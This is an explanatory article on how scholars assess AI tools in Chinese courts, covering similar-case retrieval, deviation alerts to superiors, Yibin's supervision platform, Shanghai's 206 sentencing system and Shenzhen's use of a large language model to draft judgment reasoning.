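# "Automating Fairness?" and the scholarly critiques of AI in Chinese courts

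## What the 2021 article argued about AI in Chinese courts

Chinese courts use software to find past judgments that resemble the case before a judge. Some also use it to warn when a draft judgment departs from those earlier results. Officials describe such tools as a way to make justice fairer. *Automating Fairness?* (2021) examined how the courts came to want them and how they could affect the power of judges. Its authors were Rachel Stern, a professor of law and political science at Berkeley; Benjamin Liebman, who directs Columbia University's centre for Chinese law; Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego; and Alice Wang of Columbia Law School. They doubted both the officials' account and the competing view abroad that China is the rising model of "digital authoritarianism", meaning rule through data and surveillance.

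### Why the courts were looking for help

The Supreme People's Court (SPC) is China's highest court, and it also makes policy for the lower courts and runs their national information systems. The Communist Party leads the political system and governs partly through the courts. Judges apply the law, but the Party also expects their decisions to support social stability and its own standing.

Papagianneas and Junius (2023) write in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* that the courts were in a serious credibility crisis when Xi Jinping took over the Party in 2012. Courts were weak compared with other parts of the state, and citizens who tried to assert their rights there often gained little. Inconsistent rulings made the crisis worse. Liebman told the law student Tim Wang, in *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts*, that many people still thought such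 rulings undermined the courts.

Judges were also short of time. At Liebman's lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Justice* (2024) at Peking University, one discussant mentioned Chinese judges who deal with 1,000 cases a year. Another pointed out that a reform of judicial posts had left fewer judges. Chen and Li's *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (2020) describes pilot AI systems that could speed up the work and widen access to justice.

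The software needed past judgments to work from, and until the 2010s hardly anyone except the parties could get them. *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* (Liebman, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) reports that collecting even a small set took personal contacts. In July 2013 the SPC opened China Judgments Online, a public website of court decisions, and from January 2014 courts at every level had to upload to it. The rules exempt divorces, most mediated disputes, cases involving state secrets and a loose category of cases that a court finds unsuitable. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023) stresses that no outside law forced the SPC to publish anything. The site held some 80 million cases by the end of 2019, according to the Sinica Podcast's *China's judicial decisions database and what it means*. By April 2026 it held almost 160 million,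 according to the University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026), and the SPC was using them to train its own large language model, an AI system that can write and summarise documents.

In April 2017 the Supreme People's Court told all courts to speed up building "smart courts", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*. The term covers much ordinary office technology, such as online filing and video hearings. The 2021 article matters mainly for what it said about the part of the programme that monitors and guides decisions.

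### How a draft judgment sets off an alert

Similar-case retrieval software compares the file of a pending case with a database of past judgments and gives the judge a list of earlier judgments to read before deciding. SPC documents of 2017 and 2018 did not define "similar", and judges disagreed about what it meant. A later SPC Guiding Opinion made the search mandatory in some cases and defined the term. Under that definition, which Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* quotes, the earlier ruling must already be in force and must resemble the new case in its basic facts, points of contention and legal questions.

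To issue a deviation warning, the software compares a third input, the judge's own draft, with the outcomes of the similar cases. If the gap is large, it automatically alerts the judge's superiors, who can begin a review. Meng Yu and Guodong Du wrote in *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (The Diplomat, 2019) that courts were using this function mainly to check criminal sentences.

In a hypothetical case, a man steals a phone and some cash from a shop. The software finds 200 earlier thefts of similar value by people with similar records, whose sentences averaged 10 months. The judge drafts a sentence of 16 months. That is 60 per cent above the average, so an alert goes to the head of the judge's division, who asks for an explanation.

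The alert shows only that the judge's sentence differs from the average, and the sentence may still be right. The judge may know something that the software didn't compare, such as that the cash was meant to pay for the shopkeeper's surgery, or the earlier sentences may have been too light. The average also doesn't show how much those sentences varied. If nearly all 200 fell between 9 and 11 months, 16 is far outside normal practice, but if they ranged from 4 to 20 months, it is fairly ordinary. The software also gives no alert when a judge drafts 10 months in a case that deserves 16.

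In Wang's interview, Liebman described two ways of building such tools. Programmers can train a model on past decisions, but it may learn their mistakes unless people check the cases first. Or experts can write decision trees by hand, as they were doing in Shanghai. A decision tree is a chain of questions (how much did the defendant steal, is there an earlier conviction?), and each answer leads towards a result the experts chose beforehand.

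Both kinds of system become outdated when policy changes. If the SPC told courts to punish small thefts more lightly, a model trained on old cases would still predict 10 months, and the first judges to follow the new policy could set off alerts. Someone would have to rewrite the branches of a decision tree. Chinese criminal policy has changed much more than that in the past. Wang reminded Liebman of the harsh "strike-hard" campaigns of the 1990s and the turn in 2007 towards fewer executions. Liebman agreed that courts would have to incorporate such changes into the algorithms.

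None of this takes the decision away from the judge, at least formally. The China Story's *Smart Courts* points out that a human still adjudicates, with help from the technology.

### Why the courts embraced AI

According to a later summary by Liebman and colleagues, "Automating Fairness?", by Stern and her co-authors, argued that both court leaders and ordinary judges thought technology could increase the courts' power and legitimacy and lighten the workload. They saw these benefits even though the software reports on judges.

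The gain in standing mattered because Chinese courts had long been weak. The central leadership had already made big data and AI priorities, so a court that adopted them showed that it was following the leadership's agenda. Publishing judgments also gave the courts a rare chance to claim to lead the world.

Databases also appealed to court leaders because they showed which judges worked unusually slowly or regularly handed down odd results, as Liebman and colleagues had noted in 2020. Supervision had become harder at the time because superiors no longer reviewed and approved judgments before judges could issue them. The SPC had abolished that system because it invited interference, and had made judges answerable for their own decisions. But it then worried that judges left alone would decide similar cases differently, and according to The Diplomat, this did happen in some courts that dropped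 the approval step early. The SPC replaced approval with comparison to similar cases. If a judgment conflicted with an earlier one from the same court or a higher court, the court's president and the head of the judge's division were to step in.

The programme offered different things to judges and court presidents. A judge with a thousand files wants help with drafting, as early users told Meng and Du. A court president wants to know which judges are out of line. The article seems right to include both motives, since control alone would not explain why ordinary judges saw any use in the tools.

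### Incomplete data and untested algorithms

Stern and colleagues accept in their abstract that the Party uses technology to strengthen social control and its own legitimacy. They object to the "digital authoritarianism" picture because it overstates how good the state's tools are. They write that the data are incomplete and the algorithms are often untested.

Solid data support the first half of this argument. In their 2020 article, the same four authors studied 1,058,986 documents from Henan, a province of nearly 100 million people with 184 courts, and used outside data to work out how much was missing. Disclosure improved a little between 2014 and 2016, but an average of 47 per cent of Henan's decisions were still missing. The gaps varied widely from court to court, and local wealth, population and the rate of mediation did not explain the variation.

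In Wang's interview, Liebman mostly blamed bureaucratic sluggishness for the many cases missing online, because digitising documents takes time and money and nobody pressed local courts very hard to do it. There was also good evidence that courts held back sensitive cases, such as those involving powerful companies. Yet courts also posted tens of thousands of divorce cases that the SPC's own rules said should stay offline, a finding that Liebman and colleagues credit to the 2021 article. This suggests that the state did not have firm control over its data.

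Missing cases can distort an alert. In the theft example, suppose the 200 cases in the database are only half of the total, and sentences in the other half averaged 14 months. The true average would then be 12 months. The judge's draft sentence of 16 months would be 4 months above that average, but the software would report a difference of 6 months.

It is less clear how much the missing data harms the courts' own tools. Meng and Du wrote in The Diplomat that the courts had gathered all the country's judgments into one database. If that was right, software using the internal database would avoid some of the gaps in the public site. The missing-data argument is therefore strongest against private companies' products and outside research, while the second complaint, that hardly anyone tests the algorithms, matters more for internal systems.

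The evidence about testing is Liebman's own knowledge of the field. Academics, journalists and campaign groups in the United States have examined the software that some courts use to predict whether a prisoner is dangerous. China has fewer independent groups that could do the same. In the interview, Liebman said of whether an algorithm is correct: "This question isn't even being asked in China yet."

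Weak tools are not harmless ones, though. A badly calculated alert still reaches a superior, and the judge still has to answer it.

### Uniform results and the duty to weigh fairness

The article's title has a question mark because uniform results are not always fair. Besides the legal rule, Chinese judges are supposed to consider whether a ruling could cause unrest and whether a poor or weak party needs support. Liebman told Wang that it was hard to see how an algorithm could take account of these considerations, and called the tension a central challenge in the article.

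Other research by some of the same scholars gives an idea of how often law and equity lead to different results. Stern, Liebman and colleagues studied 9,485 tort cases (claims for compensation after harm) and found courts imposing liability on people who had an ethical obligation to the victim but no legal one. Some had merely taken part in an activity with the victim, while others controlled the place where the harm occurred. The courts stretched the law to spread the loss through a community and acknowledge the victim's trauma.

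A tool's response to such rulings would depend on its design. A decision tree that follows the statute would treat them as deviations. A model trained on past judgments might learn to treat them as normal if they were common enough, and might then flag a judge who kept strictly to the law. Either way, the decision about how much equity to allow moves from the judge in the case to whoever designs the software or selects its data.

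Liebman thought it was too early to tell whether the SPC would use AI to push judges away from basing decisions on equity and social stability, or whether those concerns would override the algorithms in a wide range of cases. Revisions in China's new civil code had already moved somewhat away from fairness-based reasoning, which points towards the first outcome.

This tension also underlies the interview's claim that AI will be most useful "in the cases where it's least needed". Routine cases are numerous and similar, so software can compare them well, but judges already know roughly what sentence an ordinary theft brings. In an unusual case, where a judge might want guidance, the software has few good matches to retrieve. The claim is persuasive about consistency but weaker about time, because saving ten minutes on each of a thousand simple files would help an overloaded judge a lot. Liebman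 did allow that AI might move cases along faster.

### Who could lose

Stern and colleagues argue that AI poses three dangers to the Chinese legal system itself: greater inequality among court users, new blind spots for the state and weaker judicial authority.

The inequality begins with the data, because anyone can read a judgment on a public website, but finding patterns in millions of them takes money and programmers. Publication had created a market for legal data, and Liebman told Wang that litigation consultants were already selling analysis to clients who could pay. A company that can estimate its chances in a particular court knows better when to sue and when to settle. Liebman did not think this was a reason to restrict the data, but the SPC capped the number of search results a user could see. It said that companies copying cases in bulk had slowed the site for everyone else. Liebman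 suspected that it also disliked companies repackaging and selling the material.

By 2024, Liebman described AI's effect on inequality as an open question, at least for the United States. In the Peking University lecture, Liebman reported both the hope that cheaper legal research would help people who cannot afford good lawyers and the fear that the rich would have good AI and the poor bad AI.

Another kind of inequality involves the people who write the algorithms, often at private companies. They choose which facts to compare and how large a gap triggers an alert, and these choices affect many litigants who will never learn of them.

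The second danger, that the state could develop blind spots, is the most surprising of the three because more data should let it see more. Gaps in the record could hide problems. If a local court doesn't publish its disputes about one powerful company, an official who checks the published cases for signs of trouble will find none there and may conclude that all is well. Alerts could also mislead officials, because the software would miss a judge who takes bribes but keeps every sentence close to the average. This claim has the least direct evidence of any in the article, and it depends on officials trusting the data more than they should.

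The theft example shows the pressure on judicial authority, the power of judges to decide cases on their own reading of facts and law. The judge can keep the 16 months but must then explain them to a superior who may have a say in the judge's career, whereas ten months would need no explanation. According to Papagianneas and Junius, one of the article's main concerns is that a sense of constant surveillance will change how judges behave, though they object that tighter control may have been a goal of the reform all along. In March 2026 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, also warned that reliance on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

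Digitisation has also given judges some protection against requests for favours. A judge can now tell a local official or a friend that the decision will go online for everyone to read. Chinese judges and lawyers told Liebman that openness was useful in this way. It seems that the same reforms can shield judges from outsiders while exposing them to their superiors, and the article's fear for judicial authority is mostly about the superiors.

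### The warning for other countries

Stern and colleagues end their abstract by cautioning that the growing interest in governing by algorithm could be intertwined with the growing attacks on the authority of courts around the world.

Liebman told Wang that Chinese courts had imposed AI on themselves, but that elsewhere a president or government could impose it on the courts. They could present as modernisation a system that in practice narrows what judges may decide. Liebman acknowledged, "We haven't seen this." "Automating Fairness?" argues that AI belongs on the list of tools that leaders might use against courts, alongside better-known ones.

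In 2024, Liebman told an audience at Peking University that American courts were adopting AI more slowly than China's, largely out of concern for due process, and were unlikely to use it to decide cases. Judges in Brooklyn, who each handled more than 800 cases a year, had asked to hear about the Chinese experience, but they were interested in record-keeping and evidence. Liebman himself suggested a modest lesson from China, which was to use AI transcripts in place of ones that cost seven dollars a page in New York. However, the warning is about who controls the software, and a country that adopts it slowly can still give control to the wrong people.

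### What the authors could not measure

"Automating Fairness?" gives a history of why courts published judgments and turned to AI, and its argument about missing data draws on counts of real documents. But the harms it describes are forecasts, which the abstract presents as risks. This is partly because there was little to measure yet. In 2020 the authors had described China's experiments with computer-assisted judging as small in scale.

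The courts hoped that openness and consistency would win public trust, but Liebman told Wang that public opinion in China is very hard to measure and that nobody had a way of finding out whether they had succeeded. The main users of the published judgments appeared to be lawyers and legal technology companies.

The effect of the alerts on judges was even harder to observe. To learn whether an alert changed a sentence from 16 months to 10, a researcher would need the judge's draft, the alert and the final judgment, but the courts publish only the final judgment.

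## What policy documents show about uniformity and political control

"Automating Fairness?" (Stern et al., 2021) warned that court software could weaken judges' authority. Scholars who have studied the plans and rules of the Supreme People's Court disagree about whether tighter control over judges is the purpose of the software or a side effect of officials' efforts to save time and treat like cases alike. Policy documents are good evidence of officials' aims because officials wrote them to tell other officials what to build and why. They are weaker evidence of practice, since a court that announces a system may use it badly or hardly at all.

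### Uniform law and closer supervision

Papagianneas and Junius credit Zheng's 2020 account of smart courts as one of the few to recognise a deliberate push for control. In Zheng's view, technology strengthens the hierarchy above judges and improves the formal quality of the law, meaning that judges consistently apply fixed rules to clearly defined facts.

A system for road-accident disputes in Sichuan province shows how software could make outcomes more uniform. Judges, law professors and programmers began building it in 2017. The software extracts facts from the police record, such as the weather and the traffic lights, and matches each to the relevant legal rule. It then searches tens of thousands of police decisions and judgments for the usual consequences and suggests a result. Drivers in similar accidents should get similar results, which a lawyer could predict. However, the software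 looks for statistical regularities rather than the reasoning that would make an earlier case binding in a common law country.

Courts also use software to assign cases to judges, whose numbers had already been cut by 43 per cent in an earlier reform. The software scores each case for complexity and each judge for workload, experience and past performance. Similar figures go into the annual evaluations on which a judge's career depends. It would be hard to build tools for comparing cases without making it easier to compare judges, because once cases are in a comparable form, a court can use them to compare its judges too.

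In 2017 the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases and write a report on what they found. This can benefit judges, who can point to the report if their ruling is attacked. It protects them best when they stay close to the usual result.

### What officials mean by fairness

Papagianneas and Junius tested the idea of deliberate control against a large body of official writing, mostly SPC opinions, which guide lower courts but are not formal law. The other sources were binding rules on online litigation, five-year plans, white papers, press releases, books by court leaders, and case studies that local courts had written for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 editions of an official report on court technology. They read the texts line by line, noted recurring ideas about fairness and then compared these with earlier scholarship.

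Officials cited corruption, human error and the conflict between uniform rules and flexibility as reasons for automating. One court praised its system because it "effectively eliminates the human factor". The Supreme People's Court hoped technology would regulate judges' discretion and make them apply the law uniformly, but courts still needed room to adjust politically sensitive decisions.

Procedural consistency receives the most emphasis in the policy documents. Papagianneas and Junius call this "due process", but they mean only that courts follow the same steps in every case, whoever is involved. A common-law lawyer would also expect due process to give a person some protection against the state. They argue that in the Chinese texts, consistent procedure is valuable because it supports the Party's legitimacy and social stability, and makes courts more convenient to use. Officials can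 therefore describe software that makes judges easier to supervise as making justice fairer.

Some of the rules look more generous to individuals. A court needs a litigant's informed consent before it moves a case online, and the litigant can withdraw that consent later. Papagianneas and Junius interpret such rights mainly as a way to keep people satisfied so that they don't protest or petition higher authorities. That may be right, but a government that cared about litigants for their own sake could have written the same rule. Papagianneas and Junius rely on other scholars' findings about Chinese courts to choose between the two explanations.

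### Does intention answer the criticism?

Papagianneas and Junius use this evidence to argue that Stern and her co-authors judge Chinese courts by liberal standards. They say the 2021 article treats reduced discretion and closer oversight as harmful by-products, when the leadership wants both. In their view, a critic who assumes courts should be independent will miss why Chinese officials see the reform as a success.

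The objection helps explain why courts took up the technology so readily, but it is less convincing as a description of the 2021 article. The two sides are closer than the objection suggests. The article's abstract already accepted that the Party uses technology to strengthen social control, and *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas 2023), a separate study of court supervision, cites Stern and her co-authors for the point that automation helps to centralise judicial power.

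Evidence that officials intended the control also doesn't show that it is fair. If "fair" means whatever helps the Party govern, then closer control is fair by definition and no wrongful judgment could count against it. Papagianneas and Junius present this definition as the official view and acknowledge that Chinese judges, litigants and scholars have other ideas of fairness. Critics can reasonably ask, without applying a foreign standard, whether people feel the fairness and justice that the leadership has promised in every case.

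The policy documents can't show whether the control works. Papagianneas and Junius say there is no empirical proof that Faxin, a national system for case retrieval and deviation warnings, makes outcomes more consistent. They expect judges to feel pressure to conform, but they infer this from the design and the political setting. Some judges have reported such pressure in studies of the tools in use.

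### How the Yibin court automates intervention

The clearest evidence of purpose comes from a platform at the intermediate court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan, which Papagianneas examined using the court's own report and rules. The platform has little to do with average sentences.

The platform grew out of a problem earlier reforms had created. Court leaders had lost the power to approve judgments, but the SPC still expected them to supervise sensitive cases. Under its 2015 rules, these were group disputes that might affect social stability, difficult cases with a large social impact, cases that might conflict with earlier rulings, and cases in which someone had accused the judge of misconduct. Leaders had to record what they did. Many held back because they feared others would treat supervision as illegal interference, and some judges resisted it in the name of independence.

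In response, the Yibin court defined these cases in detail and turned the definitions into lists of items that software could check. If 60 workers sue a factory for unpaid wages, for example, the platform scans the new file and uses a decision tree to identify a labour dispute with many litigants. It then flags the case to a court leader, who must choose a response from a menu or give a reason for rejecting the flag. The platform also records any flag the leader ignores.

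The leader can read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge for a report or replace the judge, but the rules forbid rewriting the ruling directly. A leader who disagrees with a ruling has to take the case to a meeting of judges or to the adjudication committee, a group of senior members of the court.

The platform can also warn the court one level above. Each court decides in advance how sensitive a case must be to trigger a warning. The higher court then either leaves supervision to the Yibin court or takes it over and gives guidance through the platform.

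The judge in the theft example triggered the deviation warning by drafting an unusual sentence, but the wage case is flagged before the judge has decided anything, because of who is suing and what the dispute is about. The court chose these triggers partly for the sake of social stability, so it is hard to call the resulting control a side effect.

But the platform also restricts the court leaders who exercise this control by limiting their options and recording which ones they use and why. Papagianneas argues that this lets the Party intervene where it thinks its interests are at stake while leaving ordinary cases to the law and making private favours harder. The argument helps explain how a reform could give judges more autonomy in routine work and less in sensitive cases.

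Even a perfect digital record will miss interventions made outside the platform, such as a conversation in a corridor. Research that Papagianneas cites found that court leaders avoided recording their interventions, and that their influence over careers could discourage judges from recording them. In November 2021 the SPC issued national guidance that listed the permitted forms of supervision, but it did not expressly ban oral instructions, and it let leaders use other measures they considered necessary.

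Papagianneas makes no claim about how these systems changed judges' behaviour. The local reports are meant to present model projects, so they are likely to flatter the courts that wrote them. Even so, the high court of Jiangxi province admitted that some local courts made little use of its comparable platform. Officials may have wanted a system that judges could not escape, but they had not yet achieved this in Jiangxi. Lower-court judges were reluctant to use the platform to object when a higher court revised their decisions, and higher-court judges disliked such objections.

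### Who answers for the judgment

In December 2022 the SPC issued an opinion on the use of AI in courts, with principles that would look familiar in many countries. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (2026), by Lim and Akdemir, two law scholars in Singapore, quotes its requirement that AI products be "free from discrimination and prejudice". The opinion also said that technology must not impair the fairness of a trial's process or outcome.

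Human judges remain responsible for their judgments. The reforms that ended the approval system hold them accountable for life for the quality of the cases they decide. This appears to guard against careless automation, and it gives judges a reason to check the software's recommendations.

Making judges responsible for their rulings can also push them to follow the software, because a judge who may have to defend a ruling years later is safer having followed it. Lim and Akdemir add that courts evaluate judges partly on their consistency with higher courts, using the same centrally managed data that the software's recommendations come from. Even a judge who doubts the software may therefore have career reasons to follow it.

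### Technology that fits the system

Chen and Li's explanation depends less on what leaders intended. They suggest that these tools spread because they relieve existing tensions in the legal system, and they expressly deny that China designed the technology to perfect its form of socialist law.

The shortage of judges gives Chinese courts an obvious reason to use software that summarises files or transcribes hearings, whether or not anyone wants to monitor the judges. In the first three months of 2019, courts distributed 7.6 million new cases among 125,000 judges, or about 61 each.

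To preserve social harmony, the SPC encouraged judges to settle disputes through mediation, and courts rated them by how often they succeeded. Chen and Li cite research on one court where a ranking of judges by mediation rate arrived on every desk on the 21st of each month. Some judges pressed people into agreements by delaying the case or threatening an unfavourable judgment.

A computer forecast could make such pressure less personal. In a newspaper story that Chen and Li recount, a company's representative consulted a machine at a Beijing court, got a forecast that the company would probably lose and asked for mediation at once. The president of a Shandong court claimed that risk assessments had calmed more than 90 per cent of disputants. The president was describing the court's own success, and a calmer litigant hasn't necessarily received a fair settlement. If the forecast is wrong,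 a litigant may voluntarily give up a good claim.

A remaining tension is that the government encourages citizens to learn the law but becomes wary when lawyers organise them. Chen and Li describe a women's legal centre that the authorities ordered to close in 2016, although the state press had praised its founder. Legal advice software can help one worker claim unpaid wages without connecting that worker to 50 others or to an activist lawyer. More than 100 courts have installed Xiao Fa, a robot that explains legal terms in everyday language and speaks in a child's voice to calm people down.

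Chen and Li surveyed about 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid about their attitudes to legal technology and their beliefs about its practical consequences. They concluded that the technology has the potential to strengthen what they call authoritarian legality, in which law orders people's lives without threatening the Party's rule. The interviews are important because people seeking legal aid have a direct stake in cheap advice. But both the survey and the interviews recorded opinions rather than the technology's effect on court judgments, so they can support only a claim about its potential.

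"Automating Fairness?" argues that the harm falls on lawyers and on one idea of the rule of law, in which people change the law by arguing about it, often with lawyers' help. Software can cheaply teach law as a set of rules to learn and follow. But a system that answers individual questions well could leave less room for anyone to say that the rule itself is wrong.

On this account, "side effect or purpose" seems too narrow a choice. Judges and court presidents can want the software for different reasons, and it can spread without their agreeing on what it is for. This explanation fits the case-retrieval tools fairly well, but it fits the Yibin platform less well because the court built that platform specifically for supervision.

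### Whether the lessons travel

Stern and her co-authors expected other countries to face similar dynamics as they adopted algorithms. Lim and Akdemir's comparison of Chinese courts with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia gives a reason for caution. They argue that shared words such as "transparency", "bias" and "fairness" conceal different aims.

If a Chinese judge drafts a damages award of 80,000 yuan when Faxin has found awards of between 30,000 and 50,000 yuan in similar cases, the system logs the difference and sends the case to a superior for review. According to Lim and Akdemir, the parties see the final judgment and its reasons, but never the suggested range or the warning. The process is transparent to the judge's superiors, whereas in common law countries transparency is supposed to let the parties understand and challenge a decision.

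Common law courts do not always meet that standard. Lim and Akdemir discuss a 2016 Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*, in which a judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The developer kept the formula secret for commercial reasons, and the court accepted statistical evidence of the program's accuracy instead. Loomis couldn't find out how the program had weighed the facts, but he knew it had produced a score and he could contest its use on appeal, which is more than the parties in the damages example could do.

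Common law courts mostly treat bias as a violation of an individual's right to equal treatment, while Chinese policy treats it mainly as a threat to social harmony and confidence in the state. Views of fairness differ too. A Chinese official may welcome software that gives similar answers everywhere, but a common law lawyer may worry that nobody has properly considered the individual defendant.

Lim and Akdemir base much of their account of China on policy texts, system designs and the scholarship already discussed, including the 2021 article. They accept that the systems may operate differently in practice and that judges may comply only superficially. Their comparison is therefore strongest on the goals for AI in each legal system.

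Court systems built with different aims can still have similar effects. Papagianneas cites research by Reichman, Sagy and Balaban, who found that the design of Israel's fully digital court system strictly channelled what judges could do, although no Communist Party supervises the courts there. The example supports a limited version of the 2021 claim, namely that software that records every step can tighten the management of judges under very different governments. Who reads the records, and whether a litigant can challenge them, will depend on the country.

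Lim and Akdemir recommend that negotiators of international AI rules spell out what each side means by a term before agreeing on it. In the case of the 80,000-yuan award, a promise of "transparency" would have to specify whether the parties can see the warning or only the judge's superiors.

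## What studies of the tools in use have found

An alert about an 80,000-yuan award matters only if judges use the software that produces it, and in July 2022 officials suggested that they all did. Xu Jianfeng, the director of the SPC's information centre, said the smart court system "now connects to the desk of every working judge across the country" (Chen, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*). The SPC gave AI a role in every verdict, and Xu reported that AI had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third. That December the state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported that judges whose drafts departed from similar cases would have to explain the difference.

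Official statistics mostly count the courts that own AI tools. Owning a tool doesn't mean that judges use it or that it changes their decisions, and it is much harder to find out how often either happens.

### From owning a tool to acting on it

The engineering paper behind the 2022 claim is more modest than the announcement. Xu, Sun and colleagues wrote in *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (2022) that the systems are "accessible at the desktops of all judges", but they also described tens of thousands of separate systems, which courts paid for and ran themselves, and complained that "information silos are rampant". In *Smart courts, smart justice?*, Papagianneas (2024) found similar variation in policy documents. When the SPC chose two provinces to pilot electronic courts, Jilin moved as much ordinary court business online as it could,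 while Zhejiang worked with the e-commerce company Alibaba on a system only for online shopping disputes.

According to an official 2023 report cited by Daniel Sprick of the University of Cologne, more than 97 per cent of courts had software that automatically sends judges similar cases, 91 per cent had sentencing tools and 98 per cent used generative AI. The last figure presumably includes much simpler software, such as programs that fill in standard forms, since what may have been the world's first systematic use of a large language model to write judicial opinions began in Shenzhen's courts only in June 2024.

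The SPC's rules required a search for similar cases only in some circumstances, according to China Justice Observer's *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (2020). The judge may not be the person who does the search. In Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts* (2022), someone who had done such searches for a judge recalled usually sending the results to the judge's assistant, who checked them thoroughly before passing them on.

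Judges who read earlier cases are not obliged to follow them. In *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, Lu Xu (2025) analysed more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and disputed the common view that the Guiding Cases, which the SPC selects as models for lower courts, bind judges in practice.

An experiment at Tsinghua University tested whether a gender imbalance in search results for similar cases influences sentencing. For *法律类案检索结果中性别偏置对用户认知的影响*, 张, 艾 and colleagues (2024) asked 72 volunteers with legal training to play the judge in three cases, read similar cases and sentence the defendants. The researchers changed the defendants' gender in both the assigned cases and the search results. The imbalance had no significant effect on the volunteers' judgement. This is mildly reassuring about one kind of bias, but the volunteers had no superior to answer to. The experiment also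 leaves open whether a list of unusually harsh sentences would have led them to sentence more harshly.

### Pressure from alerts and templates

Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, based on fieldwork and documents, describes how court software brings judges' superiors into their decisions. The paper covers compulsory case retrieval, deviation alerts and judgments that AI drafts from templates. Court authorities often decide internally what counts as a similar case. If a draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, some platforms propose a correction, and the judge must justify the departure to court leaders before going ahead. A judge with hundreds of other files waiting may decide to conform instead, even if they expect the leaders to agree with them.

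Templates can limit judges' choices earlier, while they draft the judgment. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province told Luo that their drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views before the judgment became final. Luo also describes judges who start from the outcome the software recommends and then look for precedents to support it. Litigants can face a similar problem when they file a case, because software that sorts claims by keyword may reject an unusual one.

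A provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". This is good evidence that supervision is part of how the tools work, as the policy documents suggested. But Luo does not name the courts or say how many judges were interviewed, so we cannot tell whether the Jiangsu platform is typical. To support the claim that appeals are becoming less meaningful, Luo would need figures on how often appeals succeeded before and after the software arrived.

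### Shanghai's 206 system

Prosecutors and judges in Shanghai use the 206 system, software for criminal cases that checks evidence, recommends similar cases and suggests sentences. In *Access to technology, access to justice*, Wu and Lin (2025) examined three ways the system assists criminal proceedings, using data from Shanghai's procuratorate, the state body that prosecutes crimes and recommends sentences to the court. The software uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect.

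Their later summary, *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, reports that cases handled with AI took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6 per cent of those made without it.

What these results show depends largely on how cases came to be handled with the tool. Suppose judges accept 80 per cent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 per cent in complicated ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI. If 86 per cent of the AI-supported cases and 52 per cent of the others were simple, judges would accept 75.8 per cent of recommendations in the first group and 65.6 per cent in the second. These rates would match Shanghai's even if the software had no effect. Simple cases also take less time, so having more of them in the AI-supported group could explain some or all of the 23 per cent.

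Even if the software did lead judges to accept more of prosecutors' recommendations, the sentences may not have become fairer, because a judge can accept a recommendation that is too harsh. The 206 system also serves both prosecutors and judges, so they may agree because they have seen the same suggestion. If the past sentences behind that suggestion were biased, following it would carry the bias into new cases. Wu and Lin say the system appears to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentencing more consistent, but they also warn of this risk.

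The fieldwork found an anchoring effect, in which the first number people see pulls their own estimate towards it. Prosecutors who had seen the recommended sentence found it very hard to depart from, even when the facts might have justified doing so. A prosecutor who would otherwise have asked for 14 months might see a recommendation of 10 and settle on 11. The same may not be true of judges, who also hear from the defence.

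The software's sentence forecast can also influence the defendant. In 87 per cent of Chinese criminal cases, the defendant now admits guilt in return for leniency. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor may show a defendant a forecast of, say, three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in exchange for a guilty plea. If similar cases properly deserved two to four years, a three-year sentence would only seem lenient.

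Defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it. The companies that supply the technology claim its workings as trade secrets. "Automating Fairness?" (2021) raised the concern that rich litigants would buy better data than poor ones. In Shanghai, the clearest inequality is between the state and the accused.

Wu and Lin also found that the system made it easier to avoid blame. When a sentence turned out to be wrong, the prosecutor, the judge and the developer could each blame someone else or the algorithm. SPC policy formally holds judges responsible, but that does little to identify where the mistake began.

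Wu and Lin propose giving the defence access to the tools and requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult AI. Judges in Shenzhen already work in roughly that order.

### Deciding first in Shenzhen

In *How do judges use large language models?* (2025), Liu and Li studied how the Shenzhen court uses an LLM to write the reasoning in judgments. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. Liu visited about 20 judges and developers between July and November 2024, according to an interview with Liu in the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (*AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？*, 2026). The court had assigned 11 judges to work full-time on the project, and Liu compared their role to that of product managers at a technology company.

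In Shanghai, a prosecutor may give too much weight to the software's number. A Shenzhen judge starts with a personal view, which should reduce that danger, but Liu and Li argue that the model may then reinforce the judge's own mistakes.

Suppose a judge orders a borrower to repay a loan, having overlooked a date that casts doubt on the contract. Writing the reasons by hand might expose the problem, because the judge would have to explain how the contract came into force. A model instructed to defend the decision can produce a fluent explanation that omits the date. A better model could make this worse, because its explanation would be more convincing.

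Liu and Li tested the idea in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence. In 2026, Liu still described it as a researcher's worry that lacked sufficient proof. But it is plausible enough to affect how courts design the tools. Courts could have the model write the best case against the judge's decision as well as the case for it.

Before the judge gives an opinion, the Shenzhen system also summarises the facts, identifies the points in dispute and suggests questions for the hearing. A judge who relies on that summary may decide independently, but on an incomplete version of the case. Wu and Lin's proposal would therefore work best if judges read the file before they saw any AI output, including a summary, though this would lose some of the time the software saves.

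Liu expects the judge-first pattern to last for at least ten years, partly because AI cannot yet assess facts well enough to decide cases. That reason could weaken quickly as models improve. Liu's other reason, that Chinese rules make the judge responsible for the outcome, is stronger because it applies however good the technology becomes.

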